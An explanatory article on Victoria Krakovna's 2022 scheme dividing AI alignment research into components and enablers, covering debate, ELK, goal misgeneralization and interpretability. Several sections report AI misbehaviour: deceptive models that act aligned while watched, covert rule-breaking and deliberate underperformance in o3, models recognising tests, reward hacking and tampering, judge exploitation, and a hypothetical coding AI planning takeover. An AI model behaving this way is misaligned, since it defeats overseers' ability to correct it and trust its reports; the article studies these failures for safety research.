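# Victoria Krakovna's division of AI alignment research into components and enablers

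## The 2022 post and the distinction it draws

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want them to do. Developers of modern AI systems pick an objective, usually a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. The score can be a poor measure of what the developers wanted, and a system that scored well in training can behave differently once people start using it.

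Some AI alignment researchers look for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge, while others study the internals of trained neural networks to see how they compute. In June 2022, Victoria Krakovna published a post, "Paradigms of AI alignment: components and enablers", that sorts this work by role. It distinguishes components, which are the elements of an aligned system, from enablers, which are lines of research that make the components easier to get right.

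Krakovna is a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. According to Tufts University's notice of a later talk, *Paradigms of AI alignment*, her best-known work is a database of cases in which AI systems exploited flaws in their objectives.

The post began as an overview talk she gave to an effective altruism group at University College London and an AI society at Oxford. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind colleague, gave feedback on the talk, and Janos Kramar on the write-up. She published it on her own blog and, on 2 June 2022, on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish and where she writes as Vika. She also included it in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), a sequence of the team's posts on how advanced AI could go wrong and what to do about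 it.

In the post, alignment means getting AI systems "to do what we want them to do". For the Tufts talk Krakovna added that they should "not knowingly act against our interests", which singles out systems that understand what people want and work against it anyway. The standard in the post is the designer's wishes, but as Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, a designer can be malicious or indifferent to harm, so a system that does exactly what its designer wants can still hurt people.

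### Three levels of specification

In this literature, a specification is a description of what a system is supposed to do. Krakovna uses three kinds. The ideal specification is what the designer has in mind. The design specification is the objective the designer implements, such as a reward function, which assigns a number to what the system does. The revealed specification is the objective an observer can infer from the system's behaviour.

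Rudner and Toner illustrate the levels with a robot that has to move a mug. The first level is the ideal outcome, in which the mug arrives within a certain time and nothing breaks. The second is the designer's attempt to express that mathematically, which might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. Such a formula has no term for a broken mug. The third level is what the robot does when it runs.

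The three levels come from a 2018 post, "Building safe artificial intelligence", in which Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and others on DeepMind's safety team divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Krakovna announced the post on LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018). Specification means making a system's behaviour match its operator's true intentions. Robustness means keeping the system within safe limits when conditions change or someone attacks it. Assurance means monitoring a system in operation and being able to restrict or interrupt it.

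A simpler version of the idea appeared a year earlier in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), for which Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues built a set of small simulated environments for testing learning agents. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures whether it behaved as the researchers intended. If the two functions differ, the researchers class the problem as one of specification, because the agent is learning from the wrong signal. If they agree, the researchers class it as one of robustness, because the signal is right and the difficulty is getting the agent to perform well on it.

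The 2022 post draws a similar distinction. A system has outer alignment when the design specification matches the ideal specification, and inner alignment when the revealed specification matches the design specification. Robustness no longer has the separate heading it had in 2018. Krakovna notes in a parenthesis that robustness problems also belong in the gap between the design and revealed specifications, but she expects them to matter less for advanced systems, while inner alignment problems remain. She does not say why. Presumably, greater capability helps a system handle unfamiliar conditions but does not correct a wrong goal.

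Krakovna defines an alignment problem as a difference between the ideal and revealed specifications. If the design specification matches both, they also match each other and there is no problem. Every alignment problem in her sense therefore involves a gap between the ideal and design specifications, a gap between the design and revealed specifications, or both, and it is worth asking which.

### An invented example

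Suppose a software company trains an AI assistant for its help desk. The company wants customers' problems solved, and this goal doesn't change.

In the first version, the developers reward the assistant for every closed ticket. Tickets close automatically when a customer stops replying, and the assistant learns that long questionnaires make customers stop replying. Anyone reading the logs would conclude that it is trying to close tickets, which is what the developers rewarded. The design and revealed specifications match, so the assistant is inner aligned. Outer alignment fails because the company rewarded the wrong thing.

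Rudner and Toner describe a similar real case. Amazon trained a tool to rate job applicants, using the résumés of people it had already hired. The company presumably wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but the objective rewarded resemblance to past hires, and the tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool.

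In the second version of the help desk, the developers get the reward right: the assistant earns a point only if the customer's problem is solved. During training, a human technician reads along and fixes the fault each time the assistant apologises to a customer. Because a solution follows every apology, an assistant that aims to apologise earns as many points as one that aims to solve problems. The assistant happens to learn to aim for apologies. After launch there is no technician, so customers get fluent, well-timed apologies but no help. The design specification matches the ideal one, but the revealed specification differs from both, so outer alignment holds and inner alignment fails. Krakovna calls this failure goal misgeneralization. She traces it to the fact that a system "only observes the design specification on the training data", which several goals fit equally well.

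The example has a third possible version, which she does not discuss. The developers again reward closed tickets, but during training a ticket closes only when the customer confirms the fix, so the assistant learns to pursue fixes. After launch, the company lets it close tickets at will, and it keeps fixing problems. Here D differs from I, and R differs from D, yet R = I. Outer and inner alignment both fail, but the company still gets what it wanted. Developers could not sensibly rely on two errors cancelling out, but the possibility means that, on these definitions, outer and inner alignment are together sufficient for an aligned system, and calling them necessary is a reasonable simplification.

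Sorting a failure into one gap or the other can be harder than these cases suggest. Someone could blame the second version on the developers, since they chose the training set-up with the technician in it. Shah's post "Categorizing failures as 'outer' or 'inner' misalignment is often confused" appeared in the same DeepMind sequence in January 2023.

### The older meaning of inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had already defined the two terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and their definition of inner alignment is narrower than Krakovna's. They were worried about one kind of trained network, which itself searches over possible actions or plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. For them, inner alignment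 means that the mesa-objective matches the objective used in training.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which is inside the system, from the behavioral objective, which the system appears to pursue when judged from outside. More formally, the behavioral objective is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring rewards from behavior, would recover. This is very nearly Krakovna's revealed specification. So she compares the training objective with what the system does, while Hubinger and colleagues compare it with the mesa-objective.

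If the apologising assistant has merely picked up a habit, with no internal search behind it, it has no mesa-objective and the 2019 definition does not apply to it. On Krakovna's definition, it is plainly a failure of inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues also allow that developers might not need to solve inner alignment if they could reliably prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. On Krakovna's definition that would not be enough, since a system with no mesa-optimizer can still behave in ways that depart from its reward. She needs this wider definition if inner alignment is to count as an element of every aligned system. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, also uses the wider sense. It credits Hubinger and colleagues with the first definition but introduces inner alignment more loosely, as the question of whether a system robustly fulfils the objective it has been given.

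Under the wider definition, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, arguably anything has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap. An objective inferred from behaviour is informative only if the system behaves as if it were consistently pursuing a goal. Krakovna assumes this when she describes the objective as the reward that the system "seems to be actually optimizing for". Rudner and Toner avoid this problem by using "revealed specification" for the observed behaviour itself, without inferring an objective.

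### Components and enablers

Krakovna defines the two groups in a single sentence. Work on components is work "focusing on different elements of an aligned system", and enablers are "research directions that make it easier to get the alignment components right". The complete list has five entries.

| Group | Entry | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Outer alignment | The design specification matches the ideal specification |
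| Component | Inner alignment | The revealed specification matches the design specification |
| Enabler | Mechanistic interpretability | Reverse-engineering the computations inside a trained neural network |
| Enabler | Understanding bad incentives | Finding out which harmful incentives AI systems are likely to have by default, and which designs might avoid them |
| Enabler | Foundations | Theory of what goals, agents and world models are |

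The division mixes conditions that a system can meet, such as outer alignment, with research activities, such as interpretability. The enablers also depend on the components, because nobody can identify an enabler without knowing what it is supposed to enable. Krakovna puts scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge, under outer alignment. But it is also a research direction that makes a component easier to get right, so her wording, read literally, would make it an enabler. She seems to mean that work on a component aims to produce the method that gives the system the property, while an enabler helps that work indirectly.

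Krakovna does not claim a great deal for the scheme. She introduces it as "my high-level view" of the research landscape and says that this is how she would divide it. She describes its parts as ingredients needed for aligning advanced AI, but she doesn't argue that the five entries are all the ingredients. The abstract for the Tufts talk puts "e.g." before outer and inner alignment, and a later abstract for the University of Maryland gives reward design and generalization as the examples instead, so she evidently did not regard the list of components as complete.

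The 2022 post omits at least one part of the 2018 taxonomy. The taxonomy counted interpretability as part of assurance, and the post lists it as an enabler. But the post has no entry for the other half of assurance, the ability to restrict or interrupt a running system. Perhaps this follows from the question Krakovna was asking. Being able to switch off a misaligned system is useful, but it doesn't make the system aligned, and it isn't obviously a step towards aligning it.

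Krakovna also does not rank the five entries against each other. She calls scalable oversight the most promising class of approaches to outer alignment, but she never says that outer alignment matters more than inner alignment, or that a component deserves more researchers than an enabler.

The word "paradigms" in the title is stronger than the post needs, and "areas" would have worked as well. In the sense Thomas Kuhn made famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a paradigm is a set of shared assumptions about theories, which problems are interesting and what counts as a solution. Krakovna's five entries don't compete the way Kuhn's paradigms do, and one researcher could work on several in the same week without changing any basic assumption.

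### Reception

The post drew little attention. It got 53 points on LessWrong, compared with 395 for Krakovna's post two months later on the DeepMind team's opinions of arguments for AI catastrophe, and four comments, two of them her own replies. One commenter called the distinction between components and enablers very useful, and nobody in the thread questioned it. Another thanked her for consolidating the field and asked about one of her suggested remedies for goal misgeneralization, that a system should "maintain uncertainty over the goal". Krakovna answered that such a system could keep track of all the goals that fit its training data, detect when they conflict in a new situation, and resolve the conflict, for instance by deferring to a human. The help-desk assistant would detect that apologising no longer went along with solving the problem, and ask.

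Michaël Trazzi later interviewed Krakovna about this post and two others for *Victoria Krakovna* (2023), an episode of his podcast, The Inside View. The extracts he chose to publicise the episode all concern the other two posts, which cover arguments for AI catastrophe and the possibility that an AI system's abilities might suddenly outpace its alignment.

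## Components: outer and inner alignment

Outer alignment would be fairly easy if people could always tell good work from bad. A company can find out whether a help-desk assistant solved a customer's problem. Judging whether an AI system's plan for a power grid is safe is much harder, and rewarding plans for looking safe rewards the wrong thing. Krakovna describes three proposals for such tasks, all of which use AI to help the person giving feedback.

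### Iterated distillation and amplification

Iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, builds a capable system out of many small pieces of human judgement. Suppose someone is choosing where to go on holiday. A developer first trains a model to imitate how this person does small tasks, such as comparing two fares (distillation). The person then works on the whole question and passes the small tasks to copies of the model (amplification). The developer trains a second model to imitate the person and the copies working together. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this second model imitates a tree of tasks two levels deep, and that further rounds make the tree deeper.

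Krakovna writes that IDA could in principle extend human judgement to any domain, as long as the overseer can break the task down and delegate the parts. Much expert judgement doesn't break down this way. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Paul Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step, because some of their knowledge is intuition built on experience. Krakovna also mentions the complaint that methods like IDA need much more computation than an unaligned system does.

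### Debate

Debate has the same aim but replaces the helpers with an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Krakovna sees debate as a way to implement amplification for language models. Its key assumption, she writes, is that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood.

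In a debate between two AIs, the judge never has to understand the whole subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent objects to a single step, which calls a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that a different version is installed. The judge then only has to look up a version number. Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal play, a debate can let a judge with limited time decide any problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

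When debaters have limited abilities, one of them can cheat. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, suppose the debate is about a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can run a quick test which shows that the number has factors. The dishonest debater says it has none, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that each range is free of factors. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

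Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might well see through this particular trick. They were more worried that they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were using, and couldn't tell these apart from honest arguments. The problem also affects IDA, which relies on breaking a question into parts too. They think people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

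Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, earning points if it is right. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last round.

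Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can only guess which estimate to challenge, and will usually pick one for a true subclaim, which is off by just 0.1. If the prover hides the error in the same way again, the next estimate is off by about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the error.

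The drawback is that some true arguments also lose, because the estimator can give slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, which is enough to overturn the conclusion of a delicate argument. So the theorem guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. An argument that splits into 100 steps, all of which must hold, has ρ = 100. If the prover has no stable argument for a correct answer, the protocol rejects the answer, which is safe but wasteful. The computation the estimator needs also grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims, a factor of about a billion when q is ten, so the prover can only split a claim into a few parts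 at a time.

An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability wrongly, and three of its authors found and fixed the error. Some condition like stability seems hard to avoid. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a new protocol and a matching lower bound. Together they show that a closely related measure of sensitivity determines exactly which problems recursive debate can solve efficiently, at least when the protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions. The advantage for truth that Krakovna assumed therefore holds for some arguments but not others.

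Recent experimental results are also mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading only one side's case didn't help. The improvement is real, but guessing would give 50%, so 57.6% is a weak basis for training. With weaker AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop was not statistically significant.

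Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They showed AI judges a proposed solution to a coding or logic problem, along with a critic's arguments about it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true of the other two pairings. They acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample.

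For outer alignment, the important question is whether developers can train a system on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held up much better. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. But in early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long texts, so the researchers had to impose a word limit. They think that debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them, which seems to conflict with the idea that truth has a natural advantage in debate.

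### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) is a research agenda of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). It aims to make a model's answers match the information the model already has.

Suppose an AI system runs a bank's accounts, and a part of it, the reporter, answers questions about them. The developers train the reporter on cases where they know the truth. The reporter can get these cases right either by translating the system's knowledge into human terms or by working out what a careful auditor would believe. The two methods give different answers only where the auditor would be wrong, and there the developers can't correct the reporter because they would be wrong too. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to find a way to train the reporter to translate what the system knows.

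According to Krakovna, ARC considers this the core of outer alignment. With an honest reporter, overseers would know the consequences of what the model does and could give correct feedback. ARC works on the problem through a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. Krakovna recommends the game to newcomers. ARC thinks it may be able to solve ELK without first settling what honesty and agency are. Krakovna is "somewhat pessimistic" about this, but she would love to be wrong, since foundational progress is hard. She doesn't explain her pessimism, but the bank example suggests a reason. To prefer the translator, developers need some account of what makes its answers honest, beyond the fact that people accept them.

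ELK doesn't fit neatly under outer alignment. Both reporters fit the training data equally well, which is also how Krakovna explains inner alignment failures.

### Goal misgeneralization

Feedback can be right every time and still not determine which goal a system learns, as with the apologising help-desk assistant. The outcome then depends on which goal that kind of network learns more easily. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect the wrong goal to have an advantage when it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent signs of progress.

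They demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin did have some effect on their behavior, since they missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have.

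Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which Krakovna co-wrote, and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the reward over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the reward's location.

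Krakovna recommends varied training data but warns that it is difficult to vary everything that matters. The CoinRun researchers knew what to vary because they had fixed the coin's position themselves. In a separate maze experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and a developer could easily overlook that ambiguity.

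More labelled data may not be the only answer. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent kept learning on the test levels without reward information from them, and it learned to go for the coin. But it had to see those levels, and developers can't always show a system new situations before it has to act in them.

The agent's goal is hard to identify even in a game this simple. Krakovna describes it as reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues made the final wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" is a better description. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions at the wall. Krakovna's revealed specification is a single objective for the whole system, but two parts of this agent had learned different objectives.

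### Learned optimization and deceptive models

Krakovna treats learned optimization, in which training produces a mesa-optimizer, as one type of goal misgeneralization. In 2022 she called it hypothetical for AI systems but likely to arise at some point. She compares it to the case of humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who often care more about other things. CoinRun is not evidence of learned optimization, since an agent can run to the right without any internal search, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate it.

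Krakovna is particularly concerned about deceptive models, which hide that they are pursuing a goal their designers don't want. Such a model behaves well in training because it understands that its designers would otherwise correct it. Its behavior in training looks just like an aligned model's, and varied training data won't help much if the model can tell training from real use.

Krakovna's post gives no example of a deceptive model, but researchers have since found some relevant evidence. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured how often OpenAI's models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, o3 did so 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to reason about written principles against such behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4%.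 However, the models often recognised that they were in a test, which made them behave better, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher. The result supports Krakovna's concern about models that hide what they do. It has little bearing on learned optimization, because a model can act covertly without an internal search or a lasting goal of its own.

Krakovna suggests debate as one remedy, since an opponent could point out deception. Kenton and colleagues ran a related test in which they prompted their model to be misaligned and then trained it. Its accuracy still improved, and more with debate than without. This is an easy case, because a model that follows a prompt isn't concealing a goal of its own.

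### Robustness

Krakovna sets robustness problems aside. This is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, such as an agent getting stuck or running into an enemy, because they should become rarer as agents improve.

But whatever supplies the reward has to be robust too. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge was at first slightly better at the problems than the model it was judging. During training, the model overtook the judge and learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Weaker judges began accepting wrong answers sooner. The judge's lack of robustness therefore mattered more as the model improved. In Krakovna's scheme this is an outer alignment problem, because the judge's verdicts are the design specification, so part of what she set aside falls under outer alignment.

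It can also be hard to tell a robustness problem from a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is following fixed rules. If the first makes the behaviour more probable and the agent still scores badly, it has the wrong goal. The test worked in a small grid world, but they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable for large systems. A 2025 Google DeepMind paper included robust training again.

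### Shah's objection

Shah's post of January 2023 starts with a quiz. An AI system writes changes to a program and earns a reward when a human programmer accepts one. During training, the programmers accept only useful changes. After release, the AI forces people to spend their days accepting useless ones. A second scenario adds that the AI wrote useful changes in training as a trick and was already planning to take over. Shah gave the quiz to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most of them called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario only adds information to the first.

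He thinks the problem is that nobody has defined the design specification outside training. The developers might have been rewarding changes that a programmer judges useful, or changes that a programmer accepts. Every reward they gave fits both descriptions. If the objective was usefulness, the AI departed from it, so inner alignment failed; if the objective was acceptance, the AI pursued it, so outer alignment failed. Asking what reward the developers would have given after release doesn't help until someone specifies whether the programmers are free or captive.

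Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests looking at the main cause instead. A failure is outer if its main cause was wrong training rewards, and inner if its main cause was how the system generalised. Shah thinks this is an improvement but doubts that most failures have a single main cause. One could also call a failure outer only if, during training, the developers rewarded behaviour they didn't want. Both quiz scenarios would then be inner. Shah accepts that this definition is well defined. But real training data usually contain some mistaken rewards, so unless a single mistake is enough to make a failure outer, somebody has to decide how many mistakes are enough.

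This objection rules out using the two components to sort failures, except in simple cases like CoinRun, where a program gives the reward and everyone can see what it would be if the coin were elsewhere. It also undermines Krakovna's definitions, because a design specification that is indefinite outside training can neither match nor fail to match the ideal one there. The components work better as a way to divide up research. Shah would keep something like this division as a plan, in which developers decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that gives it, and then look for new situations where the system would behave badly and fix the problem. Building the feedback process roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and the search for bad behaviour to inner alignment. If good feedback has to reward the right action for the right reasons, then detecting deception is part of giving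 feedback, so ELK can count as work on outer alignment.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to the plan itself. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he describes the plan as finding an objective that captures what people want, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else.

Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, and its objective is a smart person's estimate of how many diamonds a plan would produce. If inner alignment succeeds, the AI will care only about this estimate and not about diamonds. It will then work against the developers by looking for plans that fool the estimator. Turner is 95% confident that objectives of this kind can always be gamed.

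Turner also denies that a reward has to describe the goal. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, although that isn't the goal. He compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Finally, he argues that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to set off the reward circuits in his brain, even though those circuits helped form his values. By the standards of the plan, human values are failures of inner alignment, and Turner thinks anyone who insists on solving inner alignment rules out the only known way of producing those values.

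Turner himself counts the argument from human beings as only about one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds in his favour. His chisel comparison also leaves more room for outer alignment work than he suggests. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained could exploit the judge's mistakes without having the judge's approval as a goal, because training reinforced whatever the judge accepted. Flawed rewards are therefore a problem even on Turner's account, and he agrees that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behaviour than bad.

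Turner objects less to looser versions of the plan, in which the reward only has to track the intended goal during training. Krakovna's version is strict, since her example of outer alignment is a reward function that "perfectly represents the designer's wishes". Turner is right that neither component is necessary in this strict sense, as the example of the help-desk assistant with the wrong reward showed. The research Krakovna lists under the two components can still be useful, but Turner would start elsewhere. He sees little point in discussing elaborate schemes such as debate while nobody can say what an AI would learn from a reward for making someone smile.

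## Enablers: interpretability, incentives and foundations

Mechanistic interpretability might answer Turner's question about what a system learns from its rewards. Krakovna describes its aim as a complete understanding of the systems people build. Developers could then see why a system did something and perhaps detect unwanted goals, which would help with inner alignment.

### Interpretability

By 2022, researchers had worked out how one image classifier recognises cars. Its car detector combines the outputs of wheel and window detectors, and responds to windows at the top of the picture and wheels at the bottom. In language models they had found induction heads, which search for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Krakovna became more optimistic that similar methods would work on advanced systems because they had worked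 on two very different kinds of network.

Krakovna also cited work showing that researchers could edit a fact in a language model by changing a small set of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. For example, they could make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden, and the change would carry over to other contexts. She took this as evidence that language models store knowledge locally, which would make them easier to interpret.

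Kevin Meng and colleagues, who developed the editing method, used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They took a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and scrambled the model's representation of "Space Needle" until it no longer produced "Seattle". Then they restored the original activity in one part of the network at a time. The parts that brought the answer back presumably carried the fact.

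If models store facts locally, edits should work best where tracing finds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They found almost no connection between where tracing located a fact and where edits worked best. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last.

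If an edit works almost anywhere in a model, its success is not evidence of where the fact was, so this part of Krakovna's inference fails. Tracing may still identify where a model carries a fact, and Hase and colleagues think it is informative about that. But it didn't help them choose where to intervene, even when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. They studied only short factual prompts and fairly small models. Still, the result complicates the idea of an enabler, because researchers can learn something true about a model without getting better at changing it.

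Many researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders. Each is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept a person would recognise. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether these features help detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, for comparison.

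The linear probe was almost perfect, even on jailbreaks it had never seen. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training data. One that used about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. The autoencoders helped the team notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods were about as good at spotting such flaws.

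Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment showed. He expects that even an autoencoder that broke activity down perfectly into human concepts might not have beaten the probe. He would count the result against interpretability in general, since in his view a probe used only as a classifier is not really interpretability. The results in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* are harder to dismiss. On synthetic data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders are less effective for acting on known concepts but especially good for discovering unknown ones, which fits most of these results.

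By December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up on complete understanding, the aim in Krakovna's definition. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a concrete task and trying the simplest methods first. In its main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Using one pair of contrasting prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This partly repaired a test of the model's alignment, which is what an enabler should do, even though the researchers understood little of how the model worked.

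Google also uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind these probes. A probe reuses activity that the model already computes, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each request. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them, and attackers who adapt to the probes still often succeed. The probes guard against malicious users rather than misaligned models. They fall under assurance in the 2018 taxonomy because they don't change what the system is trying to do.

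### Bad incentives

Interpretability is more useful to someone who knows what to look for, and Krakovna's second enabler, understanding bad incentives, can help with that.

Her first example is specification gaming. An agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks, and it learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. A robot hand trained by human evaluators who watched it through a camera learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it only seemed to grasp the ball. Krakovna expected such gaming to get worse as systems got smarter. Pan and colleagues had found some support for this in 2022. In several simulated tasks with flawed rewards, more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted.

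Recent results are less clear. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often language models that use tools exploit flaws in their tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never did, although they solved more of the tasks than GPT-4o. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are also far less likely to cheat. Greater ability gives a model more ways to exploit a flawed reward, but developers can presumably train against the exploits they know about.

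Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in the gridworlds that Krakovna and her colleagues built in 2017, where a hidden performance function measures what the researchers wanted. They gave the models a text map and a list of actions, but didn't explain the goal or the rewards. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile, and it identified this loop in its written reasoning. They call this reward hacking, but the loop was not an effective exploit, because GPT-5-mini earned an average reward of only 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by completing laps as intended.

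Their tomato-watering world is a better example, because an agent in it can make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward but 3.4 on the hidden measure. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward in some of these worlds. This widened the gap between the two measures, because the models settled on strategies that earned reward early and never found the safer ones.

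Side effects arise because designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone. If a robot's reward doesn't account for a vase in its path, the robot will knock the vase over to save time. Krakovna has worked on ways to measure an agent's impact on its environment, but she says these measures need improvement before they suit more complex settings.

Reward tampering goes further than gaming because the agent interferes with the reward itself or the channel that delivers it. Krakovna illustrates it with a gridworld containing rocks, diamonds and a movable word, "reward". The designers want diamonds, but the agent can earn more by pushing the word next to a rock, because there are more rocks.

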